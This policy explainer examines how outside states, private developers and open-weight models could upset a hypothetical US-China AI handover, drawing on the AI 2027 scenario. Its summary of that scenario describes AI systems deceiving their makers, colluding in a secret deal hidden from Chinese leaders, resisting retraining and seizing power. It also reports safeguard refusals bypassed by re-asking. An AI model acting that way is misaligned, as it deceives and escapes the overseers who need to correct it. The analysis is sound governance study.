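# Non-party states and private developers during a bilateral AI handover

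## What a two-power AI handover is and who stands outside it

A bilateral AI handover is a staged agreement in which two rival powers dismantle their national AI systems and transfer those systems' work to a joint successor, a new system they build together. In practice the two powers are the United States and China. No government is known to have proposed such an agreement. The idea comes from people who write about the risks of advanced AI and want to know how two states could end an AI arms race when neither trusts the other with the technology.

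The case for a handover starts from the risk that an AI system better than human experts at research, hacking and weapons design could let its owner disarm or overthrow a rival. Each power therefore races for fear of coming second. A treaty that only capped AI would leave both with national systems and a lasting temptation to cheat. Under a handover, the two powers agree on what a successor system must do and design it together, so that each can check it for hidden loyalties to the other. They then replace their national systems with it in small, matched stages. Once the successor runs most of the computing hardware on both sides, it can enforce the agreement itself.

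Only the two powers sign the handover agreement. Other governments, private companies and anyone with a copy of a published model could keep developing AI while the two powers carry out the exchange. The outsiders to a handover are those it does not effectively bind.

### Consensus-1

The best-known description of a handover is *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a month-by-month story, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. An American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese one, DeepCent, which trails it by about two months. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best model, Agent-4, is working against them, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in the "race" ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the "slowdown" ending.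 Both endings include a joint successor named Consensus-1.

In the race ending of AI 2027, Agent-4 designs a more capable system, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests instead of its makers'. By 2029 both countries have filled their arsenals with AI-designed weapons. As a way out, the American and Chinese AI systems propose to jointly design Consensus-1, along with its hardware, to promote the flourishing of both nations and everyone else. The United States then replaces Agent-5 with Consensus-1 on all its chips under international monitoring, and China does the same with its own system. AI 2027 presents the deal as a sham because neither system shares its government's aims, so Consensus-1 reflects a compromise between the aims of the two AI systems. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

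In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds a line of models that follow their makers' intentions, culminating in Safer-4. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, does not follow its makers' intentions, and in July 2028 it secretly offers Safer-4 a trade. The two divide the resources of outer space, with the larger share going to the American side. They write a decoy treaty for the public that gives both governments almost everything they want. The AI Consensus-1 exists to enforce the treaty, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it, and the same mechanism enforces the secret version. Safer-4 tells the White House all this, but the Chinese leadership hears only about the decoy.

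The slowdown ending also describes the swap more fully. Chip factories change over to tamper-evident chips that can run only treaty-compliant AI. Each country refits its data centres in increments, timed so that both finish together and neither gains by backing out. They can start with the most important chips, which deters betrayal early on. The work takes several months. According to AI 2027, the two countries do not have to find every old chip. A supermajority of compliant chips on both sides is enough, because a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war against its own machines.

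A side note in the race ending considers a betrayal at or before the halfway point. A country that breaks the deal when the swap is 30% complete must fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the successor, as well as all of its rival's infrastructure. Secret data centres do not help much. Both sides can hide some, but once the successor runs on most of a country's hardware, the successor has a duty to find them. The scheme therefore needs no goodwill between the two governments.

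The handover does depend on two other things, both of which the scenario acknowledges. Somebody must know how to make a superhuman system reliably pursue a written goal, which is impossible today, and each side must be able to check that the other is really replacing its system. In the race ending, the first condition fails, and humanity dies even though the swap goes smoothly. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call the scenario a forecast and say they recommend neither ending. A third limit, which they do not discuss, is that the hardware used to find hidden data centres belongs to the two parties and does not give them the same control over data centres in other countries.

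### Four kinds of outsider

Other states protest in the scenario but have very little power. In October 2027 America's allies are outraged to learn that Washington has been showing them obsolete models, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China. In the slowdown ending, a few months before the deal, Russia hints at "strategic countermeasures" and some Europeans call for their own AI effort, but they lack the capability. No third state is a party to either version of the treaty, and the scenario doesn't describe what any of them does during the months of the swap. Afterwards, in the slowdown ending, they join a world government that has United Nations branding but is obviously under American control.

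The scenario covers companies inside the two powers in more detail. In the slowdown ending, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US government direct private industry for national defence, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five American companies that trail OpenBrain. Most of their computing power goes to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI hardware rises from 20% to 50%. The companies' leaders cooperate in exchange for places in the merged project. Hardware equal to another 20% of the world total remains scattered around the United States in small clusters and critical uses. The president does all this in November 2027 to protect a lead over China, about eight months before any treaty exists. The race ending has no equivalent step, and the trailing American companies are not mentioned again.

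That omission looks more important now than it did in 2025. AI Futures' follow-up scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors only one month behind it, because several companies were by then competing for the lead. A president in that position would have to close firms almost as capable as the one he kept.

Companies outside the United States and China are a separate problem because neither Washington nor Beijing can legislate for them. A handover could reach an AI developer in Paris or Seoul only through its own government or through the firms that supply its chips and cloud computing. *AI 2027* includes no such company.

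The last group has no government. It consists of people who use open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with enough hardware can run or modify them. A state can forbid its companies to publish more of these models, but it cannot recall copies already released. How much they matter to a handover depends on how far they trail the best closed models. The two endings leave them out, apart from a passing remark that activists talk about open source.

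International law protects other states' choice to stay out. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that codifies how treaties work, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a non-party state without its consent. Article 35 requires the state to accept any obligations expressly and in writing. A legal commentary, *Article 34 General rule regarding third States*, traces the Article 34 rule to the sovereignty and independence of states and to an old maxim that agreements neither harm nor benefit third parties. The commentary adds that the rule is not absolute. The main exception is custom, since a treaty's content can come to bind outsiders once states in general treat it as law, but custom usually takes years to form and the swap in *AI 2027* takes months. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, though it accepts much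 of the text as customary law.

A treaty between Washington and Beijing could not oblige India or France to stop training models. It could oblige the two parties to pressure India or France, for example by withholding chips. Companies would be bound only if a state wrote the treaty's commitments into its own rules, because a treaty of this kind applies directly only to the states that sign it.

Kokotajlo's group seems to have reached a similar conclusion when it moved from forecasting to recommending. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the group called for a deal among all the major world powers, with a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the proposal, called "Plan A", write that it would include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own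 companies, and the others would check that it did. The proposal's backers put the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%.

### How an outsider can upset the bargain

One danger is that an outsider overtakes the parties. The parties have reasons to slow down while they exchange their systems. They need engineers to inspect the successor, they must take hardware offline to refit it, and they want to keep the two sides level. Suppose an outsider trails by *L* months and keeps its old pace while the parties advance at a fraction *s* of their normal speed. The outsider catches up after *L* ÷ (1 − *s*) months. If it starts six months behind, it catches up in six months if the parties stop and in twelve if they move at half speed. *AI 2027* describes a small case of this between the two rivals themselves. OpenBrain spends October 2027 training a safer but weaker model, and by December it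 has lost its two-month lead over DeepCent.

Developers who trail the leaders often progress by copying them, and they slow when the leaders do. They also need hardware. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A's supporters estimate that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect, and believe that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep up. That is a reasonable answer to the risk of smuggling, but it does not cover a government that never signed the agreement, bought its chips lawfully and trains its models openly.

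The other danger can arise even if the outsider is weak, as long as one of the parties worries about it. Chinese planners might accept the swap with the United States but want to keep one national system running in case Britain, Japan or some private laboratory turns hostile. American planners could not tell whether that reserve was meant for Britain or for America, since the same machines would serve against either. They would keep a reserve as well, and the exchange would not be completed. As the 30% example shows, a country is deterred from betrayal by the share of its own infrastructure that would fight for the treaty. Whatever it holds back reduces that share and adds to the forces it could use for a betrayal.

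Outsiders are rarely neutral, which makes the problem worse. Most states with serious AI industries are American allies, and Beijing could fairly object to disarming on equal terms with Washington while Washington's allies do not disarm at all. The Soviet Union raised a similar objection about British and French submarines in its nuclear talks with the United States.

A joint successor that defended both parties against everyone else would remove the case for a reserve. It is unclear whether Consensus-1 would defend them in this way, because its overriding instruction concerns the treaty between its two makers. Each government would also have to trust the successor to defend it against third countries, which takes much more trust than letting it police a rival. Some would conclude that the successor has to be universal.

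### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In practice, the United States and China have so far agreed only to talk about AI. President Trump received President Xi in Washington in late September 2026. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a bilateral channel for communication about incidents. The dialogue's name overstates its content, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of every sort. The Chinese text, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents alongside the American one, calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither announcement limits any model, chip or training run.

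The channel was only an outline. The White House gave no starting date and, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted, did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Both governments would first need laws requiring their own companies to report such events, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on events that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. Even a hotline like this depends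 on each government having some control over its private developers.

Neither Trump nor Xi described the talks as a step towards anything like joint control. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and said China wanted the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. After the summit, Trump told reporters that the Chinese wanted to halt American progress and that the United States would keep its large lead, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*.

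The two met again on 19 November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, where they were due to settle the details of the channel that day. Hours before, Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). The meeting lasted about an hour, and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, joined them afterwards for talks with nuclear arms on the agenda. The Chinese account of the two-way meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Washington had tightened its restrictions on remote access to advanced chips the same week.

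The two governments also disagree about which countries should help set the rules for AI. In November 2025 Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that could set rules for all countries, while the United States rejected regulation of AI through international bodies, according to Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). Some other countries want to take part. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Shenzhen that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk" and that international frameworks were overdue. For now, Washington will discuss AI with Beijing but refuses to be bound by a wider body, so third countries have no forum in which the two powers would have to answer them.

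In a piece published in June, the historian Niall Ferguson saw "little sign" of an AI arms control agreement between the two countries (Ferguson 2026). The autumn's meetings have done little to change that. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said after the September summit that its modest results might already be close to the most the relationship can bear, because China is near enough to the American lead to believe it can catch up. A handover would require each government to open its most valuable system to the other's engineers and then switch it off. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Trump and Xi expect to meet next at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December 2026. Their trade truce is due to run out on 10 January 2027.

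## Private developers and open-weight models

The two powers could regulate most leading AI developers under their own laws. As Chan points out in *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese companies build the vast majority of the world's top models, and the most powerful AI chip clusters are in the same two countries. Before either government could trust an exchange of systems, each would have to stop its own companies and prove to the other that it had.

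### Companies inside the two powers

American companies are currently constrained mostly by their own promises. The newest are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and set up an independent board committee to receive the auditor's findings.

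Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the government appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method. None of the four commitments obliges a company to stop a training run or to tell the government what it is building. The text leaves open the possibility that its steps may one day become law. Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and the head of the chip designer AMD attended the ceremony without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Amazon's missing signature matters here because the company published the strongest American open-weight model two months later.

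California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to register the services they offer to the public and control what those services produce. Both are binding, but neither limits how much computing a company may use to train a model.

A government would first need the legal power to order its companies to halt. The American president in *AI 2027* relies on the Defense Production Act. The Act is untested as a basis for an order to stop training, and a company with billions of dollars at stake would probably sue. Beijing faces fewer obstacles. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin.

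A government would also need to know what its companies have, including unreleased models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out how states could find the hardware through chip sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Checking that researchers have stopped is harder, and the draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers for that. The White House accord's outside auditors could do part of this work, since they would already have access to the companies. For now the companies choose the auditors, who have no duty under the accord to report to Washington or Beijing.

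### Mistral and the companies abroad

The French company Mistral is an example of what a developer outside the two powers can do. On 6 October 2026 it launched a preview of Mistral Large 4, a model with one trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. Mistral trained it from scratch in about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). The company planned three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity specialists and government authorities, and kept training the model meanwhile. By 29 October it had published the weights (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

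The hardware gives a rough idea of the training compute. A Grace Blackwell chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at a precision commonly used for training. Four thousand of them running at half that speed for two months would do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and a more speculative 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By this estimate, a European company can now carry out a training run somewhat larger than GPT-4's.

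The French government decides whether Mistral may train and release another open-weight model like Large 4. The United States and China could try to restrict Mistral's future chip purchases, but they could not switch off the machines it already owns. A handover might even help Mistral's business, because governments that did not want to depend on a system designed by the United States and China would have a reason to pay for an alternative. Mistral markets itself as independent and advertises Large 4 as a European-trained model that customers can run on their own servers.

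Mistral also shows how staff can carry expertise abroad. Its three founders had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta before they started the company in Paris in 2023. A ban in the United States and China would leave thousands of people with similar skills unable to do the work they wanted, and other governments would compete to hire them. Qi Haotian, who responds to Chan in the same collection, argues that commitments between states cannot be enough because talent, models and cloud services cross borders.

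Companies can move too, though governments can slow them. Manus, a maker of AI agents founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. After Meta agreed to buy it, China's commerce ministry began reviewing in January 2026 whether the deal complied with Chinese export rules. Since October 2022, the United States has required its citizens to get a licence before helping China make advanced chips. A handover could include similar rules for AI researchers, although a democracy would find it hard to keep them all at home.

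Hardware is the main constraint on relocation. Researchers can take their knowledge with them, and a thief could carry a trillion-parameter model on a pocket-sized drive, but neither can take a data centre. Mistral released Mixtral 8x22B a year after its founding, using a training compute that Epoch AI speculatively estimates at 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Mistral took another two and a half years to increase its training compute about tenfold. Researchers who emigrated when the exchange began could hardly build a rival from nothing before it ended. However, they could join a company that already had chips, and that company would then progress faster than its record suggests.

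### How far open-weight models trail

The frontier lag of an open-weight model is usually measured as the time between it and the first closed model to reach the same score. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated the average lag since January at four months, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, they took the best open-weight model so far and found the latest date on which the world's leading model was not clearly better.

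The result depends on what "clearly better" means. Edwards and Emberson re-sampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This test is generous because a model can pass it while probably still being a little worse. When they required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. They also thought their method might understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on benchmarks with secret questions and because the leading companies do not release everything they have.

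*How far behind are open models* (Håvard Tveit Ihle and co-authors, 2026) uses 17 benchmarks to measure how long open models take to match a score first reached by a closed model. Open models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are kept secret, probably because some developers train on the public questions or on very similar material. Faulty hosting may explain part of the difference, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and hosting faults can lower the scores. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found a lag of about eight months when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

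The skills that could upset a handover matter more to it than the average across all skills, and hacking is the best measured of them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports results on 70 short tasks, with each model given five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. AISI also ran simulated attacks on a corporate network, which take 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In these, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of models from 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

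AISI cautioned that when it produced its figures, open models had not yet matched Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large gains in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported on a later joint test by AISI and CAISI. Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks at the time, completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 real flaws in Chrome, it never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so 20 times.

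The gap has varied since then. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on a public index on 3 December and found Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the closed frontier. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* had suggested that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months, because Washington had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers had made their models harder to copy. The real gap in ability is probably closer to eight months than three, but a government that feared being overtaken would still plan for the shorter gap.

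### Who would remain outside

Most of the developers behind these numbers are Chinese. Moonshot makes Kimi, Zhipu makes GLM, and DeepSeek and Alibaba also publish strong models. Chinese companies led the open-weight field for most of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. A US-China agreement would cover all of them, and Beijing could order them to stop publishing. The agreement would also cover Amazon, whose Ergo was the best American open-weight model on Raschka's list and trailed the frontier by 177 days.

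Mistral is the most obvious developer outside the United States and China. Its lag has to be estimated from indirect evidence. Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on Raschka's index, so Large 4 should have been at least three months behind in early December. Mistral claimed in October that Large 4 pushed it back towards the open-weight frontier, which suggests that it had fallen behind. If Large 4 is about as good as Ergo, it trails by six months on public benchmarks, and by close to a year if secret benchmarks nearly double the gap, as in Ihle's data. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues expected a longer lag, with the next developer after the United States and China reaching the same point "likely in a couple of years". Large 4 makes the shorter estimates more plausible, so six months to a year is a reasonable guess for the best company outside the two countries.

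Even a six-month lag would probably outlast a swap as short as the one in *AI 2027*. Outsiders might also slow down if the leaders did. Some developers are thought to rely on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable model, but several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. If the two powers withdrew their best models from public use, outsiders would lose access to those outputs.

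Developers outside the agreement would keep any weights already published. Beijing could stop Moonshot from releasing another model, but Mistral, or anyone else with enough chips, could continue training Kimi K3.1 Pro from where Moonshot left off. Every well-equipped outsider would therefore start with a model at least as good as the best open-weight model available on the day the two powers signed.

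### What holders of published weights can and cannot do

A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban a customer, fix a faulty safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI's researchers stress that publishing the weights permanently ends all of these options. People can download the files, pass them on and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. A government can close a website or forbid companies to host a model, which would stop most casual users, but it cannot find every copy. Chan suggests that Washington and Beijing agree on common limits for what models will help with, but those limits work only while somebody controls the model.

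Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection either, since anyone with the weights can often reverse that training cheaply. Even without reversing it, AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals of hacking tasks by asking again a few times. People with the weights can also adapt a model to a special purpose, connect it to software tools and run many copies at once. One long simulated network attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices. Kimi K3, given initial access to a network, could attack small and weakly defended businesses without human help.

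The largest models still need substantial hardware. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte of memory, which is too much for twelve of Nvidia's H100 chips but not for sixteen. Scher and colleagues priced sixteen at about $500,000 in 2025. A criminal group or a small company could afford that, and much smaller models run on a good desktop computer.

Adapting a published model to a new task takes a small fraction of the computing used to train it, but a clearly more capable successor has usually needed another large training run. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need about 38 years to do this, while Mistral's 4,000 newer chips would need about three weeks. Someone who has only the weights therefore stays near the level of the last release, so defenders' advantage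 grows as long as the two powers' own systems, or the joint successor, keep improving.

### How quickly training gets cheaper

That comparison holds for today's methods, but developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing, so smaller groups will later be able to afford a training run that only a large company can afford now. How soon depends on the annual rate of improvement, and published estimates of it differ widely. Epoch AI estimated about 3x a year in 2024 and 6x in December 2025. That same month, MIRI's technical governance team suggested 60x.

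The table starts from a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today and divides that figure by each rate. The times in brackets are for sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, running at half speed. They would need about four years to train the capability today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
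| 3x | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP (16 months) | 3.7 × 10²² (54 days) | 4.1 × 10²¹ (6 days) |
| 6x | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP (8 months) | 4.6 × 10²¹ (7 days) | 1.3 × 10²⁰ (4.5 hours) |
| 60x | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP (24 days) | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ (10 minutes) | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ (under a second) |

The last cell cannot be right, because 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations are only enough to train a fairly small model of one billion parameters on about 200,000 words and word fragments, roughly the length of two novels. Extending a 60x rate for five years is unjustified. The estimates measure different things, though, so the figure is not simply a mistake.

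The 2024 estimate is based on how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predict text. The compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every eight months. The plausible range is five to fourteen months, which is an efficiency gain of about 1.8x to 5.3x a year. Models learn to predict text in the first and longest stage of training, so the estimate leaves out most of what developers have since gained from later stages, such as rewarding a model for solving problems correctly. Epoch AI's newer estimate of 6x a year is just above the 2024 range.

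MIRI's 60x measures how fast followers catch up. It compares the first model to reach a score on a broad set of tests with later models that reach the same score using less training compute. The followers benefit from better methods, but also from distillation, from practising on the tests, and from knowing what is possible. Epoch AI's table of models shows how much these other factors matter. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which scored 147.4 on the ECI and took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, though Epoch AI calls that figure speculative. Sixteen days later Alibaba released an open-weight Qwen3 model that scored 145.8, within the margin of error, and had taken 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a hundred times less. A catch-up rate counts that difference as progress, although algorithms did not improve a hundredfold in sixteen days.

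The catch-up rate applies to outsiders at first, because they are following the leading models. Once a handover slowed or hid those models, progress would probably fall back towards 3x or 6x a year. Over a six-month exchange, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 1.7 at the lowest rate and less than eight at the highest, which changes little for a group with sixteen chips. But at 6x a year, after three years a cluster that now needs four years for the job could do it in a week. Whoever enforces the agreement would therefore have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, or restrict research that reduces the compute needed for training.

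### Training across many small sites

Developers could also combine small groups of chips at different sites. They normally train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange results after every step, and ordinary internet connections are far too slow for that. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a workaround called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before sharing its changes with the others, which cuts the traffic between sites by a factor of hundreds.

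The method works at a modest scale. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train INTELLECT-1, a ten-billion-parameter model, on machines spread over three continents. That took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token (fragment of text). In 2026 a group called Covenant AI trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, using nearly 5 × 10²³ FLOP by the same rule. That is about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 took, but about a twentieth of what DeepSeek V4 Pro took and a thousandth of what Grok 4 took.

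Cost would not stop a hidden network from using more training compute. Matching DeepSeek V4 Pro's training compute in a year would take about 615 H100s running at half speed, or 39 sites of sixteen chips. That would cost roughly $20 million at the 2025 price, before any losses from slow connections. Memory is a tighter limit. Under DiLoCo, every site has to hold a complete copy of the model along with the working data for training, and sixteen H100s have enough memory to train a model of roughly 100 billion parameters, but not a trillion. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which is about that size, scored 140.8 on the ECI in August 2025, slightly less than OpenAI's o1 scored the previous December.

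Splitting one larger model between sites would avoid the memory limit, but the sites would again have to exchange data at every step. Researchers are working on compressing that traffic, but so far have shown it only with models much smaller than the leading ones. A company like Mistral does not need to spread out its training, because it can train openly in its own data centre. Spreading it out is mainly useful to people inside the two powers who want to keep training after their government has told them to stop.

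## Third states that hold chips, data centres and suppliers

Mistral trains its models in Europe, but an American company designed its chips, a Taiwanese company made them, and the memory inside them probably came from South Korea. Washington and Beijing rely on the same suppliers. In *AI 2027*, chip factories switch to tamper-evident chips before the swap can go ahead. Most factories that can make advanced chips in large numbers are in Taiwan and South Korea, so the two powers would need third states' help to build the joint successor's hardware. Some third states also host, or will soon host, enough chips to train a rival to that successor.

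### Chokepoints in the chip supply chain

The supply chain for AI chips has several chokepoints, which are steps that very few firms or countries can perform. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs), prints the circuits onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. For the finest circuits it needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. In a step called packaging, TSMC then mounts the finished silicon beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which deliver data fast enough to keep the chip busy. Epoch AI tracks advanced wafers, packaging and HBM as the three critical components of AI chips. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, almost all the computing power behind notable AI models comes from one foundry in Taiwan.

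| Step | Main suppliers | Likely effect if exports stopped |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands), with mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf (Germany) | Factories keep running but struggle to expand |
| Light-sensitive coatings and the tools that apply them | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Chipmakers use up their stocks of coatings within months |
| Advanced wafers and packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Most production of new AI chips ends |
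| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Output falls to what the remaining memory makers can supply |

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists memory and packaging, rather than wafers, as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. Venkat Somala of Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that high-bandwidth memory made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

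China has its own chip factories but still depends on foreign suppliers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It projects that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. South Korea could therefore slow both powers, but at great risk, because American troops defend it and both its memory companies own factories in China.

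Using a chokepoint also tends to weaken it. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three materials that Korean electronics companies needed. Korean chip factories kept running, and the government paid companies to develop local substitutes. By the time Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, Korean firms were buying less from it. A third state that cut off supplies to the two powers during a handover could expect both to develop substitutes on a larger scale.

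### What the Netherlands could withhold or sell

The Netherlands already keeps ASML's best machines, its EUV models, out of China. The Dutch government let the export licence lapse in 2019 under American pressure, and ASML has never delivered one there. Since September 2023 the company has also needed a licence to export the more advanced machines of the previous generation.

To withhold EUV machines from the American side, the Dutch government would have to stop ASML from supplying TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and Micron, and this would take time to have an effect. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, background research for a scenario about Europe's place in AI, assumes that chipmakers will have about 700 EUV machines by 2031. It projects that growth in the world's AI computing capacity will slow from about 2.2x a year now to 1.25x in 2031, mainly because of bottlenecks around these machines.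 If ASML stopped deliveries on the day the two powers signed, chipmakers would keep using the machines they had, and a swap lasting several months would be over before the missing deliveries affected them.

A halt to servicing would work faster. ASML's engineers help maintain the machines and supply spare parts. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could also disable TSMC's machines remotely, as a precaution against a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. If the Dutch government threatened this, the two powers would have to take its views on the handover seriously.

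The Dutch government has reasons not to use ASML as leverage. ASML develops and builds EUV light sources in San Diego, so Washington could hold up its production in return. China has shown that it can retaliate too. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Beijing blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia packages in China, carmakers began to run short, and the Dutch government suspended its order within two months.

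The Netherlands could also sell machines to states outside the handover. A buyer would need a working foundry to use them, and foundries take years to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began making advanced chips there in volume in late 2024. Rapidus, a foundry company backed by the Japanese government, received its first EUV machine in December 2024 and planned mass production for 2027. A state that ordered machines on signing day would gain nothing from them during the swap, but it could make its own chips a few years later. If the two powers wanted the joint successor to last, they would need a Dutch promise about exports, and the Dutch government could ask for a say in the successor's design in return.

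### Where the world's AI chips are

Customs and production records show where the chips go. Epoch AI's import database, updated on 12 November 2026, covers chips delivered since 2022. The United States has received 72% of the computing power and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18% or so. Europe 2031 estimates Europe's share at about 5%, but it measures the power capacity of data centres, so its estimate does not match Epoch AI's figures exactly.

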